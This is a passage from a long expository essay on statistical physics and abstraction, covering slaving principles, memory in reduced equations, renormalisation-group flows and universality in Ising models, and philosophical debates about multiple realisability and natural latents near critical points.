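The free energy of the field has one more term, c(∇m)², which adds only one parameter, c, and raises the energy wherever the magnetisation varies in space. This term also makes neighbouring regions fluctuate together, over a correlation length that equals √(c/a) above Tc. Regions much further apart than this fluctuate almost independently, so the number of variables needed to describe the field fully grows in proportion to the volume. One average can replace the field only when the magnetisation is nearly uniform.

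### Slow variables near an instability

Landau's expansion gives the equilibrium value of an order parameter, but closure also requires that the parameter's current value predict its future values. The physicist Hermann Haken studied this problem in systems such as lasers, which a steady supply of energy keeps away from equilibrium. *The Role of Synergetics in Science* defines his slaving principle as a theorem that reduces a system's variables to its order parameters close to an instability. Under this principle, a few slow variables determine the values of all the fast ones.

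Two variables are enough to show how this works. Suppose that

x′ = εx − xy
y′ = −γy + x²

where a prime means the rate of change with time, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1. When both variables are small, x grows on a timescale of 1/ε = 100, while y decays on a timescale of 1/γ = 1. Within five units of time, any excess in y falls to less than 1% of its initial value, whereas x on its own grows by only about 5%. So y is almost always close to the value at which its rate of change is zero, which is y = x²/γ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

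x′ = εx − x³/γ.

The equation no longer contains the second variable, and x settles at ±√(εγ) = ±0.1, depending on its initial sign. The right-hand side is minus the slope of −εx²/2 + x⁴/(4γ), which has the same two-valley shape as Landau's free energy below Tc.

The error is small because the timescales differ by a factor of a hundred. While x is growing, y lags slightly behind it, with a value of about x²/1.02. Near the final state, small disturbances in the full system die away at a rate of 0.0204, compared with 0.02 in the reduced equation. If ε is 1 instead, the timescales are equal and the reduced equation no longer matches the full system. The full system spirals into its final state, overshooting it repeatedly, but the reduced equation approaches it from one side because a single equation of this kind cannot overshoot.

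In a plot of y against x, the system drops quickly onto the curve y ≈ x²/γ and then moves slowly along it. Mathematicians call such a curve a centre manifold. The centre manifold theorem guarantees that one exists near an instability if only a few patterns of motion are about to grow and all the others decay at a definite rate.

An order parameter can stand in for any number of fast variables. Suppose a million of them, y₁, y₂ and so on, each obey yᵢ′ = −γᵢyᵢ + cᵢx², and x′ = εx − x × (the sum of all the yᵢ). If every γᵢ is much larger than ε, each yᵢ stays near cᵢx²/γᵢ, and x′ = εx − gx³, where g is the sum of all the cᵢ/γᵢ. This equation has one variable and two constants, ε and g, in place of a million variables and two million constants. It doesn't show how much each of the million terms contributes to g, but predicting x doesn't require that information.

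*Cooperative phenomena in systems far from thermal equilibrium and in nonphysical systems* finds close analogies between the instability at which a laser begins to emit and instabilities in fluids, and applies similar ideas to networks of neurons and to social groups. Hohenberg and Krekhov are more cautious. They describe patterns such as the rolls that form in a fluid layer heated from below, and show that very different systems obey equations of the same form near a similar instability, but they regard the analogy with phase transitions as formal rather than physical. The reduction holds only close to the instability, which is not necessarily where a pattern-forming system is most interesting.

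In a wide layer of fluid, the strength of the rolls can vary from place to place, so the reduced description is again a field. The equation for this field has few parameters, but some of its solutions are chaotic in both space and time, and the number of variables needed to follow them grows with the size of the layer. Slaving removes the fast variables, but this helps only a little when many slow ones remain.

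### Slow variables from conservation laws

Air in a room is not near an instability, yet a few quantities describe it well because some quantities are conserved. If one part of the room has too much energy, the surplus can't vanish. It has to travel to the places with too little, and this takes longer the farther it has to go.

Hohenberg and Krekhov distinguish conserved from non-conserved quantities by the rate at which a ripple in the quantity dies away. For a quantity that is not conserved, the rate stays above some minimum at any wavelength. For a conserved quantity that spreads by diffusion, the rate is Dk², where D is the diffusion coefficient and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. In still air, where D for heat is about 2 × 10^-5 square metres per second, a temperature ripple with a wavelength of one millimetre shrinks to 37% of its size in about a thousandth of a second, and one with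 a wavelength of one metre takes about 20 minutes. Both times are much longer than the time between a molecule's collisions in the same air, which is less than a billionth of a second.

A simple fluid conserves mass, energy and the three components of momentum. Fluid dynamics describes the fluid by the densities of these quantities, which are five numbers at every point. If the density and temperature are constant, the flow field alone is enough (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020, *Projection operators in statistical mechanics*). It obeys the Navier–Stokes equation, in which the flow's rate of change depends only on the present flow.

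Conservation laws partly explain why some averages in a gas can be used to predict one another's future, which averaging alone could not explain. The average fourth power of the molecules' speeds is just as steady as the average energy. But collisions conserve energy and don't conserve this fourth-power average, so within a few collisions it reaches a value set by the temperature, and an observer who knows the temperature learns nothing new from it.

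Broken symmetry can also create slow variables. Moving every atom of a crystal by the same distance takes no energy, so a displacement that varies gradually across the crystal takes almost none, and the restoring force is weak. These displacements form sound waves, and Sethna derives that their frequency is inversely proportional to their wavelength. In steel, a sound wave one metre long oscillates about 6,000 times a second, while individual atoms vibrate about 10^13 times a second. Jeffrey Goldstone argued that such slow waves arise whenever a continuous symmetry breaks, although superconductors turned out to be an exception. The Ising model has no such waves because its spins cannot turn gradually from up to down.

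### Reduced equations acquire memory

The two-variable example also shows what happens when there is no gap between fast and slow. The equation for y has an exact solution:

y(t) = y(0)e^(−γt) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γs) x(t − s)² ds.

Putting this into the equation for x eliminates y without any approximation. However, the rate of change of x now depends on past values of x, with weight e^(−γs) for the value s units of time ago. It also depends on the unknown starting value y(0). If γ = 1 and x changes over about 100 units of time, the weight decays to nearly zero long before x changes much. The integral is then almost x(t)²/γ, which is the slaving result. If γ = 0.001, values of x from hundreds of units ago still matter.

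The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, which Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed, extends this calculation to any number of variables. In the simplest version that te Vrugt and Wittkowski present, a retained variable A obeys

A′(t) = ΩA(t) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) A(t − s) ds + F(t).

The first term gives the effect of A's present value, the integral gives the effect of its past values, and F is a fluctuating term that depends on the initial state of the discarded variables. F looks like random noise to an observer who tracks only A, even though the underlying motion is deterministic. With several retained variables, Ω and K become matrices.

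Chorin and Stinis, in *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory*, stress that the equation is an identity. They explain its memory term with a billiard table on which an observer tracks only three of the balls. Suppose the second ball, which is tracked, hits the seventh, which is not, and the seventh later hits the third. The third ball's motion now depends on where the second was at the first collision. An observer who ignores the seventh ball can account for this only by keeping a record of the past.

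Chorin and Stinis show that replacing the discarded variables with their averages usually fails. In one example, they simulated two oscillators in which the position of the second affects the frequency of the first. They fixed the initial state of the first oscillator, drew the initial state of the second at random many times, and averaged the results. The average position of the first oscillator gradually decayed to zero because the runs drifted out of phase. The equation with averaged forces was accurate for a while, but its solution kept oscillating forever.

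The memory becomes negligible when the retained variables include all the slow ones. The formalism cannot identify these variables, as te Vrugt and Wittkowski acknowledge, so a physicist still has to choose them. If the physicist describes a fluid by its mass density alone, the equation remains exact, but momentum and energy are also slow and their effects reappear as memory. Chorin and Stinis mention a similar case, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts among other things. The length of its memory can change dramatically depending on whether the reduced model keeps all the unstable patterns.

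Researchers often assume that memory is short without checking. *Application of the projection operator formalism to non-Hamiltonian dynamics* (2009) repeats Zwanzig's point that the approach is most transparent when the timescales are clearly separate. Chorin and Stinis find it astonishing that so many theories still assume this separation decades after Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright found a long memory in a typical physical system. In Alder and Wainwright's simulated fluids of hard particles, a particle's velocity stayed correlated with its earlier values for an unexpectedly long time. The particle sets the surrounding fluid in motion, and because momentum is conserved, this motion fades slowly and keeps pushing the particle.

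A system with a long memory may still need only a few variables. If γ is 0.001 in the two-variable example, x alone has a long memory, but x and y together have none, so one extra variable restores closure. Even a memory that fades as a power of time, like the one Alder and Wainwright found, is approximately a sum of a few exponentials over any limited period, and each exponential needs only one extra variable. But when many discarded variables are slow and each affects the retained ones differently, adding a few variables doesn't remove the memory.

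## How does renormalisation separate what matters from what does not?

Near its critical point, a magnet contains patches of aligned spins in every size, with smaller patches of opposite spins inside them. Larger patches last longer, so there is no gap between fast and slow variables. Renormalisation removes the finest remaining detail in small steps, adjusting the theory's parameters at each step to compensate. After many steps, some parameters have grown and others have almost vanished.

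### One step with block spins

*Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) describes the procedure that grew out of Leo Kadanoff's idea of block spins. For example, one can divide a square lattice of Ising spins into three-by-three blocks and replace the nine spins in each block with one block spin that points the same way as the majority. A block with six spins up and three down becomes a single up spin, and a lattice of 900 by 900 spins becomes one of 300 by 300.

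Many arrangements of the original spins produce the same arrangement of block spins, and adding up their probabilities gives the probability of that block arrangement. These probabilities define an energy function for the block spins that leaves the free energy of the whole system unchanged. Finally, rescaling makes the distance between neighbouring blocks the new unit of length. If each block is three spins wide, a correlation length of 30 lattice spacings becomes 10.

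If the block spins interacted only with their nearest neighbours, as the original spins do, the whole step would amount to replacing the coupling K = J/T with a new value K′. Usually they also interact with more distant blocks, and in groups of four or more. Early calculations kept a convenient selection of these couplings, which made their errors hard to control. In 1971 Kenneth Wilson instead started with every coupling that the symmetries of the problem allow. One step then turns a list of couplings into another list of the same kind,

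K′ = R(K),

and the rule R can be applied again to the result.

Each list of couplings is a point in what Butterfield and Bouatta call a space of theories in *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014). Repeated steps move the point along a path, and the pattern of all these paths is the flow. A fixed point is a list of couplings that a step leaves unchanged. Since every step divides the correlation length by three, a system at a fixed point must have a correlation length of zero or infinity.

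Wilson's iteration can end in three ways. Away from a transition, the blocks eventually become larger than any correlated region, and the couplings between them shrink to zero. At a first-order transition, the couplings grow without limit. At a critical point, they approach a fixed point where they are finite and non-zero and the correlation length is infinite.

### The Ising chain, worked exactly

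For a chain of spins, the rule R is a single short formula. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024) derives it by decimation, which removes every second spin instead of taking a majority.

Consider three neighbours, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and add up the two possible values of the middle one:

e^(K(S₁+S₃)) + e^(−K(S₁+S₃)).

This equals e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling K′ between the outer spins would give them weights proportional to e^(K′) and e^(−K′). The two descriptions match if the ratio of the weights is the same, so e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is equivalent to

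tanh K′ = tanh² K.

In a long chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, and tanh² K is the correlation between spins two places apart. Removing the middle spins doesn't change the correlations between the remaining ones, so neighbours in the new chain are as strongly correlated as second neighbours were in the old one.

If K starts at 1, four decimation steps reduce tanh K from 0.76 to 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and then 0.01. The surviving spins, which were originally 16 places apart, are then almost independent. The correlation length starts at 3.7 spacings and halves at each step. As *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) points out, decimating the chain creates no new kinds of coupling, so the calculation is exact.

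Cooling the chain only delays this outcome. At K = 10 the correlation length is about 240 million spacings, but 28 halvings reduce it to about one. The only fixed points are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and infinite K, which corresponds to absolute zero. If tanh K is slightly below 1, the gap roughly doubles at each step, so 0.999 becomes 0.998 and then 0.996. The chain therefore has no phase transition at any temperature above zero, although mean-field theory predicts one.

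### An unstable fixed point in two dimensions

Suppose we remove every second spin from a square lattice, in a checkerboard pattern. Each removed spin had four neighbours, and summing over its two values links all four of them. The remaining spins acquire a coupling between nearest neighbours, a weaker one between diagonal neighbours, and one that involves four spins at once. The next step creates still more couplings. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) describes this proliferation as typical of decimation.

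To continue by hand, we have to approximate. The exact first step gives a nearest-neighbour coupling of ¼ ln cosh 4K and a diagonal coupling of ⅛ ln cosh 4K. If we keep only the nearest-neighbour coupling, K′ is always smaller than K and the transition disappears, as in the chain. But the diagonal coupling also favours alignment. A crude way to include it is to add it to the nearest-neighbour coupling and ignore the four-spin one:

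K′ = ⅜ ln cosh 4K.

This rule has a fixed point at K = 0.507. Starting from K = 0.49, slightly on the hot side, it gives 0.482, 0.472, 0.456 and 0.434, and the values continue down to zero. Starting from K = 0.52, on the cold side, it gives 0.526, 0.534, 0.547 and 0.565, and the values continue to rise. The fixed point is unstable and separates the temperatures at which the magnet orders from those at which it doesn't.

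Lars Onsager's exact solution of the two-dimensional model gives a critical value of K of 0.441, so the approximate value is about 15% too high. The approximation is more accurate for the rate at which the flow leaves the fixed point. Each step multiplies a small deviation by 1.45 and the lattice spacing by √2, so the deviation grows as the 1.07th power of length, compared with an exact power of 1. This accuracy is partly luck. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* reports that Wilson got rather poor results when he tried an approximate decimation in 1975.

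### Relevant and irrelevant parameters

Near a fixed point, physicists combine the couplings so that each combination changes independently of the others. A step that rescales lengths by a factor b multiplies a combination's deviation u from the fixed point by b^y. The combination is relevant if y is positive, irrelevant if y is negative, and marginal in the rare case that y is zero.

Small differences in y lead to very large differences in parameter size after a few steps. If each step rescales lengths by a factor of 2, ten steps multiply a parameter with exponent +1 by 1,024 and divide one with exponent −1 by 1,024. If the two started out equal, the relevant one is then about a million times larger. Ten doublings only increase the length scale from the spacing of atoms to about a third of a micrometre.

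The three-dimensional Ising model has two relevant parameters, the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the exponents of both precisely. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates for the irrelevant parameter that decays most slowly.

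| Parameter | Exponent y | Effect of ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | 2.48 | multiplied by about 30 million |
| Distance from the critical temperature | 1.59 | multiplied by about 60,000 |
| Slowest irrelevant parameter | −0.83 | divided by about 310 |

To reach the critical point, an experimenter has to adjust one control for each relevant parameter. A magnet needs the right temperature and zero field, and a fluid needs the right temperature and pressure. The irrelevant parameters don't need adjusting, because the flow removes them.

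Renormalisation removes irrelevant parameters slowly. The best simulations use lattices up to about 200 spins wide, and at that scale the slowest-shrinking irrelevant parameter still has about 1% of its original size, enough to distort a precise measurement. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* describes how to reduce this error by modifying the model so that the parameter is nearly zero from the start. The modified models have the same exponents as the ordinary Ising model, but estimates of those exponents converge much faster.

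A parameter can be "irrelevant", in the technical sense, to how a system behaves near its critical point and still help determine where that point is. For example, water has its critical point at 647 K and carbon dioxide at 304 K, and the difference depends on the details of their molecules.

### Why fluids behave like magnets

The flow explains universality, the fact that systems made of different parts behave identically near their critical points. Many theories differ only in their irrelevant parameters. When their relevant parameters are zero, the flow carries them all to the same fixed point. The theories that reach it form a universality class.

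Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, illustrates this with a magnet in which spins interact with both their nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Strengthening the second-neighbour interaction changes the critical temperature and the constants that multiply the magnetisation, the field and the distance from the critical temperature. The equation connecting these three quantities keeps the same form, which is the counterfactual stability that Hüttemann and colleagues described.

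Evidence for a common law came well before the theory. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim collected the densities of liquid and vapour in coexistence for eight substances, as *Gas-Liquid Phase Transition in Statistical Mechanics* recounts. He divided each density and temperature by its value at the critical point, and the data fell on a single curve. In the formula that *Effective interaction dependence of the liquid-gas phase transition in symmetric nuclear matter* (2010) attributes to him, the difference between the two densities is

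(ρ_liquid − ρ_gas)/ρ_c = 3.5 × (1 − T/Tc)^β, with β = 1/3.

Mean-field theory predicts β = 1/2. When a fluid comes a thousand times closer to its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks by a factor of 10 if β is 1/3 and by a factor of about 32 if it is 1/2. Kadanoff writes that 1/2 clearly does not fit Guggenheim's data.

Guggenheim's curve is weaker evidence for universality than it looks. His substances, which included argon, nitrogen and methane, have simple molecules with similar forces between them, so their curves agree even far from the critical point. Universality predicts a common β but not a common factor of 3.5. Guggenheim did not think the critical region was special. The agreement between fluids and magnets is stronger evidence, because the forces that align spins in a solid have little in common with those between molecules.

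The best current value of β for the three-dimensional Ising class is 0.3264. It follows from two other exponents, ν = 0.62997097 and η = 0.036297612, through the relation β = ν(1 + η)/2. The exponent ν describes how fast the correlation length grows near the critical point, and η describes how correlations decay with distance at the critical point. Chang and colleagues calculated both with the conformal bootstrap, a method that rules out values inconsistent with general requirements on scale-invariant theories. The method doesn't use a renormalisation flow, so it is an independent check on renormalisation results.

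Renormalisation passes this check, apart from a small discrepancy. Its standard expansion, taken to sixth order, gives ν = 0.6292 ± 0.0005, about 0.1% below the bootstrap value. O. Schnetz has since computed seventh- and eighth-order terms. Shapoval and colleagues used his results to estimate the exponents and still found a slight but systematic disagreement. They suspect that the expansion converges slowly, perhaps because it omits some contributions.

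Experiments are much less precise. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two measurements of β for fluids, 0.324 and 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. They differ by more than these errors allow, but both are far from 1/2. Liquid mixtures, and magnets whose spins point along a single axis, also roughly agree with the Ising exponents.

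The universality classes are narrower than the early data suggested. Using values published in 1971, Batterman puts superfluid helium in the same class as ordinary fluids because its β of 0.359 was close to theirs. But helium's order parameter is a complex number and so has two components, and *Relating Theories via Renormalization* assigns three-dimensional magnets with one, two and three components to different classes. The modern value of β is about 0.349 for two components and 0.326 for ordinary fluids, which is too small a difference for the early experiments to detect reliably.

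Physicists are still working out which systems belong to the Ising class. *Critical Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Three Dimensions is Consistent with Ising Universality* (2025) examined simulated particles that propel themselves and separate into dense and dilute regions. Such particles are never in equilibrium, yet the main estimates of β were close to the three-dimensional Ising value of 0.3264. Measuring the distance from the critical point in another way gave 0.369 ± 0.011. The paper also counts this estimate as consistent with the Ising value, although the two differ by almost four times the stated error. Two earlier studies of similar particles in two dimensions found values of β clearly different from the two-dimensional Ising value.

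Butterfield and Bouatta argue that universality is essentially what philosophers call multiple realisability, as in Fodor's example of money, which takes many physical forms. For fluids and magnets, physicists can calculate why different realisations obey the same law. This calculation requires a renormalisation-group flow, and nobody has written one down for money.

### The central limit theorem as a fixed point

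Renormalisation also applies to ordinary sums of random numbers. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each one. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives this by treating the variables as spins and combining them in pairs. Each step adds two independent blocks and divides by √2:

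new block = (block 1 + block 2)/√2.

Adding the variables coarse-grains them, and dividing by √2 rescales the result. Every bell curve centred on zero is a fixed point, because the sum of two independent variables with that distribution, divided by √2, has the same distribution.

To see what happens to other distributions, Jona-Lasinio considers small departures from a bell curve and sorts them into independent types, numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each step multiplies a departure of type k by 2^(1−k/2). Type 0 would change the total probability, so it cannot occur. The next four have familiar interpretations:

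- k = 1 shifts the mean, and its factor is √2, so the mean is relevant.
- k = 2 changes the variance, and its factor is 1, so the variance is marginal.
- k = 3 makes the distribution lopsided, and its factor is about 0.71.
- k = 4 changes the weight of the tails, and its factor is 0.5.

All the later types shrink even faster. After enough steps, only the mean and variance of the original distribution remain. For example, the waiting time for a radioactive decay has a lopsided distribution, with a skewness of 2. Ten steps add up 1,024 such waiting times, and the sum has a skewness of 0.06.

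This version of the theorem requires independent variables with the same distribution and a finite variance. Other versions allow the variables to have different distributions as long as no small group of them dominates the sum, which is why the many small genetic effects on height add up to a bell curve.

The theorem fails when the variance is infinite. Suppose a lamp one metre from a very long wall points in a random direction towards it. The position of the spot of light follows a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite. The average position of 1,000 spots has exactly the same spread as the position of one. *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group* (Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues, 2010) shows that such distributions are also fixed points if the rescaling changes. For the lamp, each step has to divide by 2 instead of √2.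 The limiting distribution still has only a few parameters, but the average is useless as a summary because it never converges to a fixed value.

Strong dependence can also break the theorem. Jona-Lasinio's example is a magnet in which spins form pairs, pairs form groups of four, and so on, with an interaction at every level that favours alignment. In a version where each spin can take any value and has a variance of 1, the variance of a block after n steps is

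1 / (1 − (2/T) × [c/2 + (c/2)² + … + (c/2)ⁿ]),

where c sets how quickly the interaction changes from one level to the next. Take c = 1.5. At T = 10 the variance levels off at 2.5, and the theorem holds despite the interactions. At T = 6 every step multiplies the variance by 4/3, so after ten steps it is about 18 times what it would be for independent spins. This temperature is the critical point. Jona-Lasinio concludes that critical points can be characterised as departures from the central limit theorem, though he adds that a general theory of such departures is still missing.

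The same mathematics therefore covers ordinary averages and critical points, but it simplifies them in different ways. Away from a critical point, the flow leads to independent blocks with steady averages. At the critical point, it leads to a theory with few parameters, although the blocks still fluctuate together at every scale. Philosophers disagree about which case is the better model of abstraction in general.

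### What the method needs

Grouping neighbours into blocks requires each block to interact mainly with the blocks around it. If every part of a system affects every other part directly, grouping neighbours is no better than grouping parts at random. A system with long-range forces can still be easy to describe, though. Kadanoff points out that mean-field theory works well when each particle interacts directly with many others, because their fluctuations nearly cancel.

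The parts must also be similar, at least on average. When the couplings along an Ising chain differ, removing a spin between couplings K₁ and K₂ gives

tanh K′ = tanh K₁ × tanh K₂.

Singh and Singh show that regular patterns cause no difficulty if the blocks match them. In a chain whose couplings alternate between two values, for example, removing two of every three spins preserves the alternation. But if a million couplings are all different and follow no pattern, one step leaves half a million different couplings, and there are fewer only because there are fewer spins. To get a simple theory, one has to describe the couplings statistically and hope that their distribution approaches a fixed point.

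Someone also has to choose how to form the blocks. A majority vote over two-by-two blocks misses the alternating order of an antiferromagnet, as does the ordinary magnetisation. Information theory may help to choose the blocks without knowing in advance which kind of order to look for. Even with well-chosen blocks, the flow may not settle into simple behaviour, and theorists have constructed systems whose flows no algorithm can predict.

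Finally, the method needs a wide range of scales. A cube of 10^23 atoms is about 46 million atoms wide, so the length scale can double 25 times. Many networks have a very narrow range. If each person in a social network knows ten others and few of these acquaintances overlap, about nine steps are enough to reach a billion people. Nine steps allow only three doublings, which reduce an irrelevant parameter with exponent −1 by a factor of eight.

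### Networks without a natural ruler

An irregular network lacks the obvious measure of distance that a lattice has. According to *Laplacian Renormalization Group* (2024), earlier methods assumed that a network's nodes occupy positions in a hidden space, where nearby nodes are more likely to be linked. These methods could then group nearby nodes into blocks, but the quality of the blocks depends on how accurate that hypothesis is.

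*Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks* (Villegas, Gili and colleagues, 2022) measures scale by diffusion instead of distance. Each node is given a temperature, and heat flows along every link at a rate equal to the temperature difference between its ends. The Laplacian is the matrix that describes this flow, and each of its eigenvalues is the rate at which one pattern of temperatures fades. On a lattice, the patterns that fade slowly have long wavelengths. A heterogeneous network has no wavelengths, but its patterns still fade at different rates, so the time heat takes to spread can replace distance.

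A network of two groups of ten nodes, with every pair within a group linked and a single link between the groups, shows how this produces blocks. Its Laplacian has one eigenvalue of zero, which corresponds to a uniform temperature, and one of 0.17, which corresponds to a temperature difference between the groups. The other 18 are 10 or more. Temperatures within each group even out in about 0.1 units of time, while the difference between the groups lasts for about 6. Between these times, one temperature per group describes the network almost as well as one per node, so each group can be merged into a single node. *Laplacian Renormalization Group* calls these merged nodes "Kadanoff supernodes".

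Villegas and colleagues apply their method to networks with characteristic scales (such as random graphs and networks made of communities), scale-invariant networks (such as random trees and two-dimensional lattices), and real networks. The method measures distance using the network itself, which is an advantage over using a hidden space. But it measures closeness for diffusion, so a process that spreads by other rules may need different blocks. For instance, an opinion that people adopt only after hearing it from several friends may never cross the single link between the two groups, although heat does.

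Some networks also lack the range of scales that renormalisation needs. Suppose that a million nodes each have ten links, placed at random. Apart from the zero for a uniform temperature, the eigenvalues of the Laplacian lie almost entirely between 4 and 16, so the fastest-fading temperature pattern fades only about four times as fast as the slowest. As heat spreads, the million separate temperatures converge to one average almost at once, with no intermediate stage that a few dozen supernodes would describe well.

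## Are critical points where abstraction works best or where it fails?

At its critical point, a magnet has only two relevant parameters and shares its critical exponents with fluids made of different molecules. But the magnetisation, which summarises a cold magnet well, is a poor summary there. Batterman writes that few features of the material matter near the critical point, but that a fluid there contains nested droplets of every size, like the patches in a magnet, and averages of the order parameter "essentially lose their meaning".

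### Correlations at a distance

Consider two spins on a square lattice. Away from a critical point, their correlation falls off roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where r is the distance between them and ξ is the correlation length. At the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, it falls as r^(−1/4). If we ignore the constant factors in front, the values are:

| Distance in lattice spacings | Exponential decay, ξ = 10 | Two-dimensional Ising model at criticality |
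|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^-44 | 0.18 |

When two spins are 100 spacings apart, knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other by about 0.07 bits at the critical point, and by less than two billionths of a bit in the other magnet. The critical correlation would fall to 0.00005 only at a distance of about 2 × 10^17 spacings, which is about 60,000 kilometres in a crystal whose atoms are a quarter of a nanometre apart.

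Correlations that decay this slowly undermine averaging. Hüttemann and colleagues state that the fluctuations of an average over N parts shrink as 1/√N if one part's correlations with all the others add up to a finite total. On a square lattice with a correlation length of 10 sites, that total is about 630. The magnetisation per spin of a million spins then typically fluctuates by 0.025, about as much as that of 1,600 independent spins. At the critical point, the total grows without limit as the lattice grows. The magnetisation per spin of a million spins is then typically about 0.4, in either direction, and halving it would take a lattice 256 times as wide.

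### Few parameters, many state variables

The two sides of the conflict concern the magnet's statistics and its exact state. The relevant parameters determine the large-scale statistics, such as how correlations decay and how often patches of a given size appear, but not where the patches are in a particular magnet at a particular moment. The gas of hard spheres also had few parameters and many state variables. A critical magnet differs in that every region carries information about distant ones.

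Counting modes gives an idea of how many variables the state needs. In a uniform magnet the modes are waves, and the overall magnetisation is the wave of infinite length. At the two-dimensional critical point, the variance of a wave is proportional to its wavelength to the power 7/4. It follows that the n longest of N waves hold roughly (n/N)^(1/8) of the total variance. For a lattice of 100 by 100 spins whose majority direction is unknown in advance, this gives:

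| State of the magnet | Share of variance in the overall magnetisation | Modes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Very hot, spins independent | 0.01% | 9,000 |
| At the critical point | about 32% | about 4,300 |
| Cold, with magnetisation ±0.96 | 92% | 1 |

With a million spins, the magnetisation's share at the critical point drops to about 18%, and reaching 90% takes about 430,000 modes.

The hot magnet does even worse than the critical one by this count, but its modes matter only for reconstructing every spin. Its distant parts are independent, so predicting one requires no information about another. In the cold magnet, it requires only one bit, the majority direction. In the critical magnet, knowing the overall magnetisation removes only the correlation from patches as large as the whole lattice. Patches half or a quarter as wide still link distant spins.

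Even at the critical point, a small block of spins has a good short summary for predictions far enough away. Many block-widths from the block, most of its influence comes from its magnetisation, because the correlations of finer features fade faster. Correlations of the local energy, for example, fall as r^(−2), so at a distance of 100 they are 0.0001, compared with 0.32 for the magnetisation. But no fixed short list of quantities covers the whole magnet at every distance.

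### When the variables themselves change

John Wentworth's 2024 post *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses the theory of abstraction to describe phase changes. A natural latent is a variable that makes the parts of a system independent once it is known and that can be recovered from different parts separately. In the post's Ising model example, the parts are distant chunks of the lattice. When the spins are weakly correlated, these chunks are already independent, so the natural latent is empty. When the correlations are strong enough, the natural latent is the consensus direction, which can be estimated from a single large chunk.

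A transition therefore changes which variables are natural latents as well as their values. The post treats this as the defining feature of a phase change and gives a second example, a gas cooled until it solidifies. Each piece of the solid reveals the position and orientation of the whole, which no piece of the gas could do. The post also says that temperature and pressure presumably stop being a natural latent. This seems wrong for temperature, because a solid in equilibrium has the same temperature throughout, and it can still be measured from any piece. It would be safer to say that freezing adds natural latents.

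A reader studying a textbook on complex systems commented on the post that critical points seem to be where "previous abstractions you can usually use break down". The comment mentioned non-local interactions, infinite correlations and massive restructuring. It is right about the correlations, but the interactions remain local. Batterman explains that the forces between molecules remain short-ranged, and that distant molecules become correlated because they belong to the same droplets.

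The definition of a natural latent helps to show where abstraction breaks down. Slightly below the critical temperature, a small chunk may lie inside a patch that points against the majority, so a chunk must be much wider than the correlation length to reveal the majority direction. At the critical point, no chunk is wide enough, and no two chunks are far enough apart to be treated as independent once a few averages are known.

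The commenter also gave the example of freezing water, whose description shrinks to about six parameters (three for the position of the ice and three for its orientation). But freezing is a first-order transition. The correlation length of water is still only a few molecules when ice begins to form, and each phase has its own good summary, so a change of variables doesn't require a critical point.

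### Batterman's generalisation

Pain, like money, is a common example of multiple realisability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, pain might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. Batterman has argued since 2000 that universality can explain how such different things come to share a property, using the renormalisation account of critical points as his model.

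Batterman's argument depends on separating two questions, which he illustrates with rainbows. The first is why a particular rainbow has its spacing and brightness, which the sizes and shapes of the raindrops in that shower might explain. The second is why rainbows have the same pattern even though the drops differ from shower to shower. Answering the second question requires showing that the differences between drops don't affect the shared pattern, and a list of explanations for individual rainbows, however long, would not show this.

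Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher to make the same point about fluids. If a large enough computer solved the quantum equations for a fluid and produced the right exponent, physicists would still not understand why the exponent depends only on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Renormalisation explains this by showing that other changes to the material do not alter the exponent. Batterman connects this stability to the autonomy of large-scale theories in general, such as those that treat matter as continuous and ignore its molecules.

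Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger object that fluids and magnets behave alike for a more ordinary reason, which is that they have the same dimension and symmetry. Batterman replies that this doesn't explain why those features matter and others don't. This is a good reply, but it also means that a similar explanation of pain would take a lot of work, because someone would have to specify a range of possible changes to brains and computers and then show which of them leave pain unaffected.

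Margaret Morrison drew a stronger conclusion from universality, arguing that if critical behaviour is the same in very different materials, their microscopic properties can't determine it. Hüttemann and colleagues reply that different sets of components can each fully determine the same result, as 13 + 11 and 10 + 14 both determine the sum 24. Alexander Franklin accepts that renormalisation gives the best explanation of universality, but argues that this explanation is itself reducible.

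### Stability without criticality

Hüttemann and colleagues object that critical behaviour is too rare to support Batterman's generalisation, and they rely on averaging instead. Human observation averages over long times as well as over many parts. A gas molecule at ordinary temperature and pressure collides about once every 10^-10 seconds, so a one-millisecond measurement averages over about ten million collisions per molecule.

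Their simulation of a magnet tests the role of large numbers. They set the temperature to 3.75 in units of the interaction strength, about 83% of the critical temperature for a cubic lattice, so the magnet was well inside its ordered phase. The program visits the spins in random order and sets each one to point up with probability

½ [1 + tanh(h/T)],

where h is the sum of the neighbouring spins. A spin whose six neighbours all point up therefore points up itself about 96% of the time. One round, in which the program visits each spin once on average, corresponds to about 10^-12 seconds in a real magnet.

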